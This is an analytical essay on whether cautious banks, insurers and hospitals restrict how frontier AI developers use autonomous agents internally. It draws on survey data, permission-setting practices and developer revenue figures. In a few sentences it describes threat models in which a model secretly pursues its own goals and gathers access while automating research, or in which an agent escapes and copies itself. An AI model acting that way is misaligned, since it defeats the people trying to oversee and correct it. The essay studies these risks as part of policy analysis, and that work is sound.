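# Whether Cautious Enterprise Buyers Limit AI Developers' Own Use of Autonomous Agents

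## The question and the chain of causes behind it

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, sell access to their models to other organisations and also use them internally. AI agents now do much of this work. An agent pursues a task over many steps by using tools (a browser, a spreadsheet, a code editor), with little or no human input between steps. Users differ widely in how much they let an agent do before a person checks its work. Regulated buyers, such as banks, insurers, hospitals and government departments, face limits on their use of AI from laws or supervisors, and often want an agent to stop early for review. Some people hope that these customers' caution will slow the growth of dangerous autonomy in general. Others think it cannot affect the developers' own research, where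 they believe the danger lies.

Anthropic's *Agents for financial services*, a product announcement from May 2026, describes ten ready-made agents built on its Claude model. One drafts pitchbooks for client meetings, another prepares journal entries at month-end, and another reads new clients' identity documents and packages doubtful cases for the compliance department. Some can work overnight on a schedule, but staff review and approve the work before anyone sends it to a client, files it or acts on it. A bank can set permissions for each tool, and compliance officers can inspect a log of every tool call. American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* describes much the same pattern for programming at Goldman Sachs. A human developer sets the specification and the regulatory parameters, a coding agent writes and tests the code, and people review the result.

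Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research. When a developer hands this work to agents, it is called AI research automation, and it is well under way. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours at Anthropic for every hour its employees worked. That figure covers the whole company, not only its researchers. An agent inside a developer may also have powers that no customer's agent gets. These include reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and launching training runs (Kwon and Casper, 2026, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*).

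A developer's own use of its AI systems is called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. A wider sense that includes a developer's own use of a model it sells to everybody suits the present question better, because the same model can run on a banker's desktop and in a research cluster. The two uses differ in their permission settings, the controls that determine which tools, data and actions an agent may use and when a person must approve. Bounded AI, the kind a cautious bank wants, is AI confined in advance through narrow tasks, limited permissions or required human approval. Most of these limits can be applied through the permission settings, so a bounded agent at the bank and a nearly unbounded one at the developer may share every trained parameter.

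### The hopeful argument

*Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America is limiting AI agents' access to consumer deposits until it has worked out who is liable for the payments they authorise, and that it wants a human to approve money leaving an account. These are outside agents acting for the bank's customers, not tools the bank has bought, but unclear liability is also a reason to limit what bought tools may do. Supervisors are pushing for similar limits. In October 2026 a global financial watchdog said that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

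*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers an economic theory to explain this. It starts from the observation that an economy can multiply the work agents do faster than it can multiply trustworthy checking of that work. An agent might produce a thousand loan files overnight, but someone still has to find the bad ones. If checking is scarce, buyers will pay for output whose origin they can verify and for a supplier who accepts a defined share of the liability. The paper expects this combination to become a key source of market power. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues more generally that uncertainty about risk keeps many enterprises from adopting AI, so whoever reduces that uncertainty can profit. It names insurance, auditing, due diligence and procurement (an organisation's formal process for vetting, contracting for and approving a product) as ways to tie profit to lower risk.

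The remaining step is that if the customers with the largest budgets want confined agents, developers will put their engineers and computing power into those agents. Open-ended autonomy then gets less of both and grows more slowly than it otherwise would.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a broad version of this outlook. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that people will stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." Their strongest example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed conservatively and leads the field. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and was heading for closure when they wrote. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor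 believe the link between safety and commercial success is causal, and that regulation played a small but helpful part.

They do not expect a person to approve every action. They argue that such a system either decays into rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor, and they put more faith in audits, live monitoring, minimal access rights and automatic circuit breakers. The hopeful argument can therefore survive without a human clicking "approve", so long as buyers keep demanding some form of control. They also name three cases in which their optimism could fail. The rewards of AI might be large enough to start an arms race, a company might be so big that its eventual bankruptcy is little consolation, or an agent might escape from some inconspicuous user and copy itself.

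### The objection

Cruise's cars drove on public streets, where passengers, reporters and the licensing authority could all see them. When an agent starts a training run inside a developer, no passenger or customer is involved. A buyer who refuses a developer's products still has no obvious way to stop the developer from using its own model internally.

Kwon and Casper note that products sold to outsiders generate information through user reports, press coverage and independent research, while internal use generates only what the company chooses to release. What a developer's agents do internally today also shapes which models a customer such as a bank can buy next year. Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced systems to go to work inside their developers first, because AI researchers are those companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, and automating their work would let the leading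 developer get further ahead. They add that a developer in such a race may cut back outside releases to protect its lead, in which case buyers would lose what influence they have.

These critics worry about loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Catastrophic risk is a wider term for the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or comparable damage to society. In one path that Stix and colleagues describe, a company gives its research work to a model without knowing that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and the model gathers access and resources through the job. No step in this path goes through a bank's approval screen.

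A cautious enterprise buyer also does not stop a consumer from running an agent on a personal computer, and has no hold over a startup with no procurement department or anyone running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters people can download and use outside the developer's control. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar limit in government purchasing. According to the paper, even strong procurement rules are unlikely to deal fully with the risks of frontier AI, since not every frontier developer sells to governments, and it is uncertain how far insurers, investors and enterprise customers will make up the difference.

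The buyers' caution may not last, either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that competition will press firms of every kind to hand authority to AI systems as those systems improve, and developers' sales staff encourage the shift. In June 2026, Katie McNamara, Anthropic's head of banking, urged a room of bankers to prepare for an agentic workforce, American Banker reported in *'Stop prompting, start delegating': Anthropic exec to banks* (2026). The hopeful argument relies on customers influencing developers, but developers plainly influence customers too.

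Neither camp has to deny that banks are careful. They disagree about what becomes of that care once it leaves the bank.

### The five links

For a bank's restriction to lower the chance of a catastrophe that starts inside a developer, five things have to be true.

1. Regulated buyers restrict what agents may do.
2. Those buyers supply enough revenue for their wishes to matter to developers.
3. Their restrictions change what developers train.
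4. What developers train for these customers, or earn from them, changes how developers use agents internally.
5. Internal use matters for catastrophic risk.

The first statement seems plausible, but it leaves open what exactly the buyer restricts. A bank might let an agent work alone on a draft for ten hours but forbid it to send anything. This limits the consequences of the agent's work but barely restricts its autonomy. If the worry is about AI that can carry out long projects unsupervised, the bank is still paying for that capability.

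How much revenue a cautious buyer brings in depends on how the developer charges. Under a subscription, cautious and bold customers may pay the same. Under usage-based pricing, revenue rises with how much computation a customer uses, and an agent that works all night uses more than one that stops every ten minutes to check with a person. A large, cautious institution could therefore matter less to a developer that charges by usage than its size suggests.

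A developer can satisfy a bank by adding permission settings, such as approvals and access rights, around an unchanged model, without reducing what the model can do for anyone else. For the third link, from restriction to training, to hold, the customer's wishes must change the model itself. The developer would have to leave some ability untrained, or train the model to stop and ask even when the settings are loose.

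The fourth link could work through the model or through money. A model trained to be deferential for banks might stay deferential in the laboratory. If restrictions cut what customers spend, the developer has less to spend on computing power for its own agents. The financial effect can also go the other way, since a bank may happily pay for a tightly bounded drafting agent and the developer is free to spend that revenue on unbounded research agents.

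The consequences depend on where the chain fails. If buyers do not really restrict agents, they have no caution to pass on. If developers' internal use matters little for catastrophic risk, the danger must lie with outside users, and a regulated buyer's limits protect against its own accidents whether or not they influence developers. The harder cases are those in which a middle link fails because the revenue is too small, the restrictions stay in the buyer's settings, or developers run their own agents by separate rules. A bank's caution would then have no direct effect on the developer, whose own use of agents may still be dangerous. There could still be indirect effects. For instance, laboratories might use monitoring tools built for banks, or legislators might copy into law what insurers and auditors first wrote into contracts. A pure loss of income would also be an indirect effect, since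 it could shrink a developer's research budget without changing how it trains or supervises anything.

Each link in the chain can also weaken the effect without eliminating it, and these reductions multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that regulated buyers supply a fifth of developers' revenue and have a proportionate influence over training, that developers act on half of that influence, and that half of the resulting change carries over to internal use. One twentieth of the original pressure would then affect internal use. Anyone who assumed that all of a bank's caution carried over would overestimate the effect by a factor of twenty.

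### Stop, delay or make safer

When people say cautious customers "hold back" dangerous AI, they may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim may be that buyers' caution stops dangerous autonomy entirely, so that nobody builds it or nobody uses it. Supporting this very strong claim would require cases in which a developer chose not to train an ability it could have trained, or trained it but did not use it, because customers would not accept it. It would also require a reason to expect the restraint to last. The claim has to hold for every frontier developer, because a single company with few cautious customers could go ahead alone. A bank's refusal to switch on a feature is not evidence for or against any of this.

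They may mean that caution delays dangerous autonomy. Evidence for this would need dates and comparisons. It might show that developers that depend more on regulated buyers automate their research later than similar developers that depend on them less, or that a fall in such buyers' spending is followed by a cut in computing power for internal agents. A slow year at one laboratory would prove little, since a chip shortage or a failed training run could also cause it. Slow adoption also doesn't necessarily mean slow development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace at which people and organisations change sets the pace at which AI transforms society, and that slowing that change can "buy valuable time". But they also expect AI's capabilities to go on improving quickly, and they treat the automation of AI research as a serious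 possibility that needs measuring. A bank that takes three years to approve an agent has therefore delayed AI in banking, but not necessarily the development of the next model.

Or they may mean that caution makes autonomy safer: the agents arrive just as soon and do as much, but under better control. Evidence for this would be a safeguard that regulated buyers had asked for, such as an approval trigger or a full audit log, running on a developer's internal agents and helping people there catch more mistakes or stop more misbehaviour. The safeguard's presence alone would be weak evidence, because approvals can turn into rubber stamps, as the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes.

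Only developers have some of the numbers that would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that they publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how each company divides its computing power. The share of research that AI performs, tracked over time, would be evidence about stopping and delaying, and the quality of oversight would be evidence about safety. The division of computing power would help to show whether money from customers ends up funding internal research. None of these figures would show that customers caused a change, so they would need to be compared with what each developer earns and from whom.

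The effects these claims describe can also work against each other. A bank's demand for logs and approval triggers might lead to monitoring so good that a developer trusts its own agents with longer jobs and wider access. Each hour of agent work would then be safer, but the agents would work many more hours, so total risk could rise or fall.

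## What cautious buyers restrict, and where their limits stop

Regulated buyers do restrict their agents, sometimes with outright bans. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026). Most restrictions are more fine-grained.

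| Restriction | What it governs | Whose conduct it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Tasks the organisation keeps away from AI | The buyer's staff and the agents they run |
| Read-only access | Whether an agent can change records or only look at them | The agent, inside the buyer's systems |
| Human approval | Which actions must wait for a person | The agent and the employee who approves |
| Limits on data retention | How long the developer keeps the buyer's prompts and outputs | The developer, in handling this buyer's data |
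| Logging | What record remains of the agent's actions | The buyer's staff, who keep and review the log |
| Approved-model lists | Which models and versions staff may use | The buyer's staff |
| Delayed upgrades | When a new version replaces one the buyer has tested | The buyer's technology team |

Only the limit on data retention regularly affects how the developer runs its own systems. A hospital can require the developer to delete the hospital's prompts after a month, or never store them, and the developer then has to run its servers accordingly. But the obligation covers only the hospital's data, so it doesn't restrict an agent that works on the developer's own code.

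Delayed upgrades can even widen the gap between buyer and developer. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) quotes Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, who advises companies to reassess their controls, in proportion to the risk, whenever they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or broaden an agent's mandate. A bank that follows this advice may still be using an older model while the developer's engineers work with its successor.

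Daly reports that JPMorgan, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley, like Bank of America, have restricted or blocked outside agents' access to customers' accounts, because the banks struggle to tell what a customer has authorised from what a rogue agent is doing. These restrictions constrain other companies' agents only when they try to access the banks' systems.

### One purchase, from vendor review to live agent

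Suppose a bank wants an agent to draft credit assessments of corporate borrowers. Cao (2026), in *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, argues that a bank must consider not only an agent's capabilities but also the limits of delegation, the consequences of errors and who can intervene. The bank decides that the agent may read company accounts and loan histories and write a draft, but may not approve a loan or contact the borrower.

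Vendor review comes next. The security team sends the developer a questionnaire, and lawyers work out who is responsible for a bad assessment. The purchase can fail at this stage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that legal and compliance departments may be unable to approve agents whose actions they cannot legally attribute to anyone. The bank is unlikely to be able to pass all the responsibility to its supplier. The law firm Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* explains that the established regulatory standard puts accountability and liability on the financial firm. That gives the bank a strong reason to restrict the agent itself.

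Once the bank signs the contract, its engineers connect the model to its systems. The model usually runs on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. The bank's software sends it the task and a list of available tools. To open a borrower's accounts, the model sends back a request, and the bank's software checks it against the permission settings before carrying it out or refusing. If the engineers never connected the payment system, the agent cannot send money through it. A credit officer reads the finished draft, corrects it and signs, and the software logs each step. When the developer releases a new version, the bank tests it on old loan files before switching.

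The bank controls the software that contains all of these permissions. An engineer at the developer can connect the same model to a research cluster through different software, with different tools and no credit officer. That software doesn't contain the bank's settings, so the engineer doesn't have to override them.

A hospital's purchase would be similar. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for controlling AI inside large organisations, proposes that a hospital limit which records an agent can retrieve, separate clinical from non-clinical uses, track where information came from and require approval or escalation for high-risk work. An agent might draft a discharge letter for a doctor to sign. These controls sit between the model and the hospital's records, and here too the developer's own research has no equivalent unless the developer builds one.

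### What a vendor review covers

The questionnaire is the obvious place for a buyer to ask how the developer uses agents internally. One widely used form, the Cloud Security Alliance's Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire, covers areas such as access control, encryption, staff vetting, change management and incident response. Version 4, from 2021, has no section on AI agents that a supplier uses for its own research. Its general questions could still apply to some of them, such as those on access control if an agent can read customer data, or on change management if it edits the product's code. Newer questionnaires cover AI but tend to focus on the product, including what data trained the model and what happens to a customer's prompts. A bank can add its own questions or seek contract terms about a developer's internal conduct, but neither is a routine part of buying software.

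Buyers often know little about even the AI products they buy. 凤凰网 reports that in a British survey of financial firms, only 24% said they understood their third-party AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own security assurances. Such firms are unlikely to know much about what the supplier's agents do in its research cluster.

Supervisors can ask for more than a single customer can. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out what Britain's Financial Conduct Authority expects of technology providers as well as financial firms, but it concerns agentic products for the financial sector. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act comes closest to an exception because it may reach further into the supplier's business. Mitton and Smith (2026) consider the act particularly important for overseeing critical third parties, and they think many large AI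 providers will perhaps inevitably become such parties (*Generative AI EU Market Survey*). But the act exists to keep financial firms running when their technology fails, so supervisors have a clear reason to examine the service banks depend on and much less reason to examine an agent that a developer uses to design training experiments.

### How many regulated firms use agents

The most useful official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA. Participation was voluntary, and firms had until 31 July to respond (Burges Salmon, 2026). Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Firms keen on AI may have been more likely to respond, so the results probably overstate adoption across the sector.

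DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the main results. Eighty per cent of the firms that completed the full survey had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. The survey distinguished four levels of autonomy, and a firm could report more than one:

- 80% had agents that support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules.
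- 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had broadly autonomous agents, which start and carry out actions with limited human involvement in real time.

Two per cent of 105 firms is about two firms. On this evidence, regulated buyers restrict what agents may do. But the four levels describe an agent's authority to act, so an agent that works alone all night on a draft could still count as decision support, the lowest level.

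Buyers may also enforce these restrictions less strictly than their policies state. DIGIT reports that 94% of these firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, with similar shares reporting leakage testing and periodic reviews.

An industry survey seems to contradict the Bank of England, but the difference may be mostly one of definition. The Cloud Security Alliance found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave the agents autonomy, according to the news site CIO Dive. If "autonomy" includes acting within fixed rules, or acting alone until an approval point, many of the British firms have autonomous agents as well. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise scepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption because "agentic" has no clear definition.

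Insurers looked more hesitant, at least a year earlier. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, the EU's insurance supervisor, ran a survey with a July 2025 deadline (EIOPA, 2025), and 347 companies in 25 countries responded. Nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage (EIOPA, 2026). Only 84 of the 957 uses they described were agentic, and DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) says those were mainly in early development. The definition of agentic was also broad. DLA Piper's examples of agentic systems already in production include chatbots that give information about claims and software that summarises customers' calls, neither of which has to do much unsupervised work.

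Official American figures cover all kinds of AI, so they don't show how many firms have agents. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) used a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026 and found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function. The rate was 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Finance is one of the heaviest users of AI and is also heavily regulated.

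There is less evidence about hospitals. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites Anthropic usage data in which software engineering dominates agents' activity, while experiments are only emerging in health care, among other fields. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, which uses the company's own customer data, similarly ranks health care sixth of eight industries, behind finance, for adoption of its coding agent, Codex.

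### Regulated firms with agents at scale

Some regulated firms have moved well beyond experimenting with agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) cites figures from the American bank BNY, where 20,000 staff are creating agents and a platform called Eliza runs over 125 AI applications. At the Singaporean bank DBS, specialised agents draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. The payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes a week that agents wrote and people reviewed.

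These cases are evidence against the view that regulated firms are reluctant customers, but the firms are still cautious. Stripe still reviews the code, and a DBS agent produces a draft rather than issuing a loan. Firms can evidently buy a lot of AI while limiting what it does, and approval points may be what lets a compliance department agree to a large purchase.

Full rollout of agents across a company remains rare. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a finding by the consultancy Capgemini that only 2% of 1,500 organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion had fully scaled their use of agents. The Bank of England's 2% is a separate figure that measures how much authority agents had rather than how widely a company used them.

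### A lasting preference or a delay

*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), a Reuters story published in The Star, reported that British banks were still running pilots in December 2025. It cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of financial firms would be using agents by the end of 2026. The British survey found twice that share months before that date, though among volunteers. Caution seems to have delayed many firms' use of agents for drafting, analysis and code by months rather than years.

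DIGIT reports that no more than 9% of the surveyed firms used agents, or planned to within the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. Automated messages to customers were more common, with 16% of firms using agents for them and 34% once planned deployments are included. European insurers expected wider use in claims, underwriting and fraud detection to take three to five years, but they gave that answer in 2025 and AI has improved a great deal since.

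Some of the reasons for this caution may be temporary. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the authentication standards body FIDO Alliance, told Daly that banks are right to limit outside agents as long as those agents lack verifiable credentials, which his organisation is working on. *Law at the Speed of AI* quotes an industry body's finding that the Asia-Pacific region has no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate, though one could emerge. The financial firm's own accountability is likely to last longer, but it doesn't guarantee that a human will always review an agent's work. If agents come to make fewer mistakes than the people checking them, a bank that must pay for mistakes could have a reason to drop the check.

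Caution seems to vary more by task than by sector. Within British finance, adoption ranges from 80% for decision support to under 10% for payments and trades. The gap between sectors can be much smaller. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an early 2025 survey in which 21% of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI, against 16% of firms across the economy. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, and a sector's rules help determine which of its tasks are sensitive. Still, an agent's task is probably a better guide to how much freedom it will get than its buyer's sector.

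Programming is among the tasks that cautious firms hand over to agents most readily. In the British survey, coding and office productivity agents were the most widely deployed. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), which describes a global survey published in April, calls software engineering the industry's most mature use of AI. Programming is also a large part of the work that frontier developers are handing to their own agents.

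## Where developers' revenue comes from

A bank's restrictions put commercial pressure on a developer only if losing the bank's business would hurt the developer financially. Until late 2026, outsiders had to piece together frontier developers' finances from leaks and executives' remarks. Then Anthropic published a prospectus for a share sale, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. A week later, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added third-quarter results.

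### Anthropic

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | |
| October to December 2025 | about $2.0 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) both give figures for the latest two quarters. Subtracting known quarters from half-year and full-year totals gives the figures for the previous two quarters. The 2026 figures are unaudited.

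Most of Anthropic's revenue is usage-based. In *Anthropic*, its running profile of the company, the research firm Sacra calculates from the filing that usage brought in $26.3 billion over the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of the total, and subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, or 21%. Usage made up 80% of revenue in the first half alone, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. So about four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue depends more on how much work customers hand over than on how large they are.

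*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue over the nine months, an average of about $1.7 billion each. A customer of that size could plausibly get a developer to change a model. It is unlikely to be a bank or a hospital, which would have to spend over $2 billion a year on one supplier's models. Software companies that resell Claude or build it into their own products are more likely to spend that much.

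Below the top five, revenue is spread widely. Rijo reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 30. About 1,900 of them passed $1 million, and about 250 passed $10 million. A year earlier, only 950 customers had reached $100,000, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). According to Sacra, the large accounts supplied 74% of the year's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest.

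A bank that pays Anthropic $10 million a year is one of the company's biggest customers but supplies only about 0.03% of its revenue, too little for the bank to expect a different model. Regulated buyers would have influence only if hundreds of them wanted the same thing, which could happen if a regulator told them all to ask for it.

Franzen notes that much of Anthropic's revenue comes without a long-term commitment from the customer, so customers can leave easily. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic lost that revenue, but it went to another frontier developer. Likewise, a bank that switches suppliers to get better controls may push developers to compete on controls, but it doesn't take revenue away from frontier AI as a whole.

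*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several possible explanations for Anthropic's slower third quarter, including a run of unpopular models, a strong release from OpenAI, and data-retention issues with Anthropic's Fable model. The data-retention issues are one hint that buyers' caution may have reduced Anthropic's sales, since regulated buyers typically demand limits on retention. It is unclear how much revenue these issues cost, and the other explanations could easily account for most of the slowdown.

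### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has submitted only a confidential draft of its prospectus, so its figures come from executives and the press. At the start of 2026, it earned about 60% of its revenue from consumers and 40% from businesses. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had expected the two shares to be equal by the end of the year, but in mid-August she told shareholders that most revenue already came from businesses. Both statements come from a CNBC report relayed in IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly confirmed that most revenue came from businesses, according to 吕's *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备* (2026).

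OpenAI's consumer business was growing too. Brockman said that annualised revenue rose 70% in the third quarter while the enterprise business doubled (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Promotes Codex as It Seeks More Enterprise Customers*, 2026). If businesses supplied 45% of revenue when the quarter began, consumer revenue must have grown by about 45%.

OpenAI also depends less on its customers than its revenue suggests. In the third quarter, it had revenue of a little over $10 billion and an operating loss of about $10.9 billion, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). It therefore spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned and had to cover the shortfall with money from investors or other financing.

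OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion through November, nearly 20% below the company's target, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Neely's *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (2026). In a memo that Neely quotes, Brockman told staff that OpenAI would sometimes "build for people and companies who can pay for a new capability" before offering it to everyone. This is fairly direct evidence that paying customers influence what a frontier developer builds first. Many banks can pay, but the memo is about customers who want new capabilities, not banks that want tighter limits on existing ones.

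Google and Meta pay for most of their AI with revenue from their other businesses. In 2024 advertising supplied about three-quarters of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and about 98% of Meta's. Google does sell its Gemini models to regulated firms through its cloud business, so it could lose some of those sales. But a hospital that turns down Gemini doesn't reduce Google's revenue from search advertising. Google may even profit when a bank chooses Anthropic's Claude instead, because it sells Claude through its own cloud, supplies Anthropic with computing power and owns part of the company. Meta has very little revenue that a cautious enterprise buyer could withhold.

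Buyers' caution would stop dangerous autonomy altogether only if it held back every frontier developer, but these two could fund their research for years without any regulated customers.

### Why the categories do not line up

It is hard to tell from Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures how much each depends on companies, because the revenue categories describe different things. "Consumer" and "enterprise" describe who pays, while "usage" and "subscription" describe how they pay. Another common label, "API revenue", describes how the model reaches the customer. An application programming interface (API) lets the customer's own software send requests to the model, normally at a price per unit of text.

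One customer can fall into several categories. According to Sacra, Anthropic's enterprise plans charge for each user's seat and then for usage at API rates, so a single bank can appear on both sides of the 79% to 21% split. A dating app that runs on Claude is a business customer, though its users are consumers. A nurse who pays for ChatGPT personally and uses it to draft notes at work counts as a consumer, though the work is in a regulated hospital. Anthropic's 11,900 large accounts include "organisations and prosumers" (individuals who use a product professionally), according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*.

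Enterprise customers supply roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and usage-based charges also supply roughly 80%. The match is a coincidence. The first figure classifies revenue by customer type and the second by billing method, so they aren't interchangeable.

Developers' headline revenue figures are comparable only if they book sales through cloud marketplaces the same way. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a hospital pays Amazon $100 for Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic would record $100 of revenue and $20 of cost if it books the sale gross, or $80 of revenue if it books the sale net.

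The size of the effect is uncertain. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* suggests that Anthropic's net revenue might be 25 to 30% below the headline figure. That looks too high, because if half of revenue passes through the marketplaces, the cloud companies would have to keep at least half of what they resell to produce a gap that large. Franzen puts Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026 at $3.17 billion, about 19% of revenue. If that spending includes the cloud companies' cut, the gap must be smaller than 19%.

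Resale through cloud providers also makes it harder to tell who the end customers are. A hospital that already has a contract with Amazon can add Claude to it without vetting a new supplier, so this route probably appeals to the cautious buyers whose share of revenue is hardest to determine.

Many published figures are run rates, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $40 billion, while its run rate was about $50 billion. Both figures can be right, because when revenue is growing, the last month of a quarter brings in more than the quarter's monthly average.

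### How much regulated buyers might supply

No frontier developer appears to report its revenue by customers' industry. Anthropic divides it by type of charge and size of account, and OpenAI's executives discuss it in terms of businesses and consumers. Alphabet and Meta report it by line of business. OpenAI ranks industries by adoption of its coding agent, but the ranking doesn't include dollar amounts. The share of revenue that comes from banks, insurers, hospitals and governments is therefore unknown.

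A reasonable guess is that regulated buyers supply 10 to 20% of Anthropic's revenue, but nothing published rules out 5% or 30%. Enterprises supply 80% of revenue, including 25% from the five largest customers, which are assumed here to be technology companies. The other enterprises supply 55%. Regulated buyers would account for about 5% of total revenue if they supplied a tenth of this remainder, and a little under 30% if they supplied half. A tenth seems low, because finance is among the heaviest users of AI. Half seems high, because the remainder also comes from thousands of software companies, law firms, retailers and manufacturers. Finance, health care and government together produce about a quarter of American economic output, and a quarter of the remainder would be about 14% of Anthropic's revenue.

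*Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) also reports a figure from the prospectus showing that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A bank that tests each new version for half a year before switching pays for older models, so customers that slow can supply less than a fifth of revenue. Some regulated buyers upgrade faster, and this limit doesn't apply to them.

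Consultancies raise the true share. Sacra reports that the accounting and consulting firm PwC uses Claude in work for clients, and that PwC helped cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. An insurer's money may therefore reach Anthropic through PwC, and a list of Anthropic's customers by industry would show a consultancy instead of an insurer. The same reasoning gives a lower range for OpenAI because consumers still supply nearly half of its revenue.

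For comparison, Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates 5 to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. At the bottom of the range, regulated buyers would account for no more of Anthropic's revenue than these customers do.

### What lost sales cost a growing company

Regulated buyers that restrict their agents rarely stop buying. If these buyers would otherwise have supplied 20% of a developer's revenue, and their restrictions halve their spending, the developer's total revenue is 10% lower. How much that matters depends on how fast the developer is growing.

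Call the lost share x and the growth rate per quarter g. Just after the loss, revenue is 1 − x times what it would have been. It then grows by a factor of 1 + g each quarter, and it is back at its old level after t quarters, when (1 − x)(1 + g)^t = 1. Taking logarithms gives

t = −ln(1 − x) / ln(1 + g).

If a company loses some of its revenue and then grows at the same rate as before, it stays below its original path, although it reaches each later level of revenue only a fixed time late. At Anthropic's most recent growth rate of 47% a quarter, losing 10% of revenue causes a delay of 0.27 of a quarter, or about 3.6 weeks. Losing 25% causes a delay of just under 10 weeks, but nearly all regulated buyers would have to leave for the loss to be that large, even if their share of revenue were close to the top of the range.

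| Growth per quarter | Delay if 5% is lost | Delay if 10% is lost | Delay if 25% is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144% | 0.7 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 47% | 1.7 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 9.7 weeks |
| 20% | 3.7 weeks | 7.5 weeks | 20.5 weeks |
| 10% | 7.0 weeks | 14.4 weeks | 39.2 weeks |
| 5% | 13.7 weeks | 28.1 weeks | 76.7 weeks |

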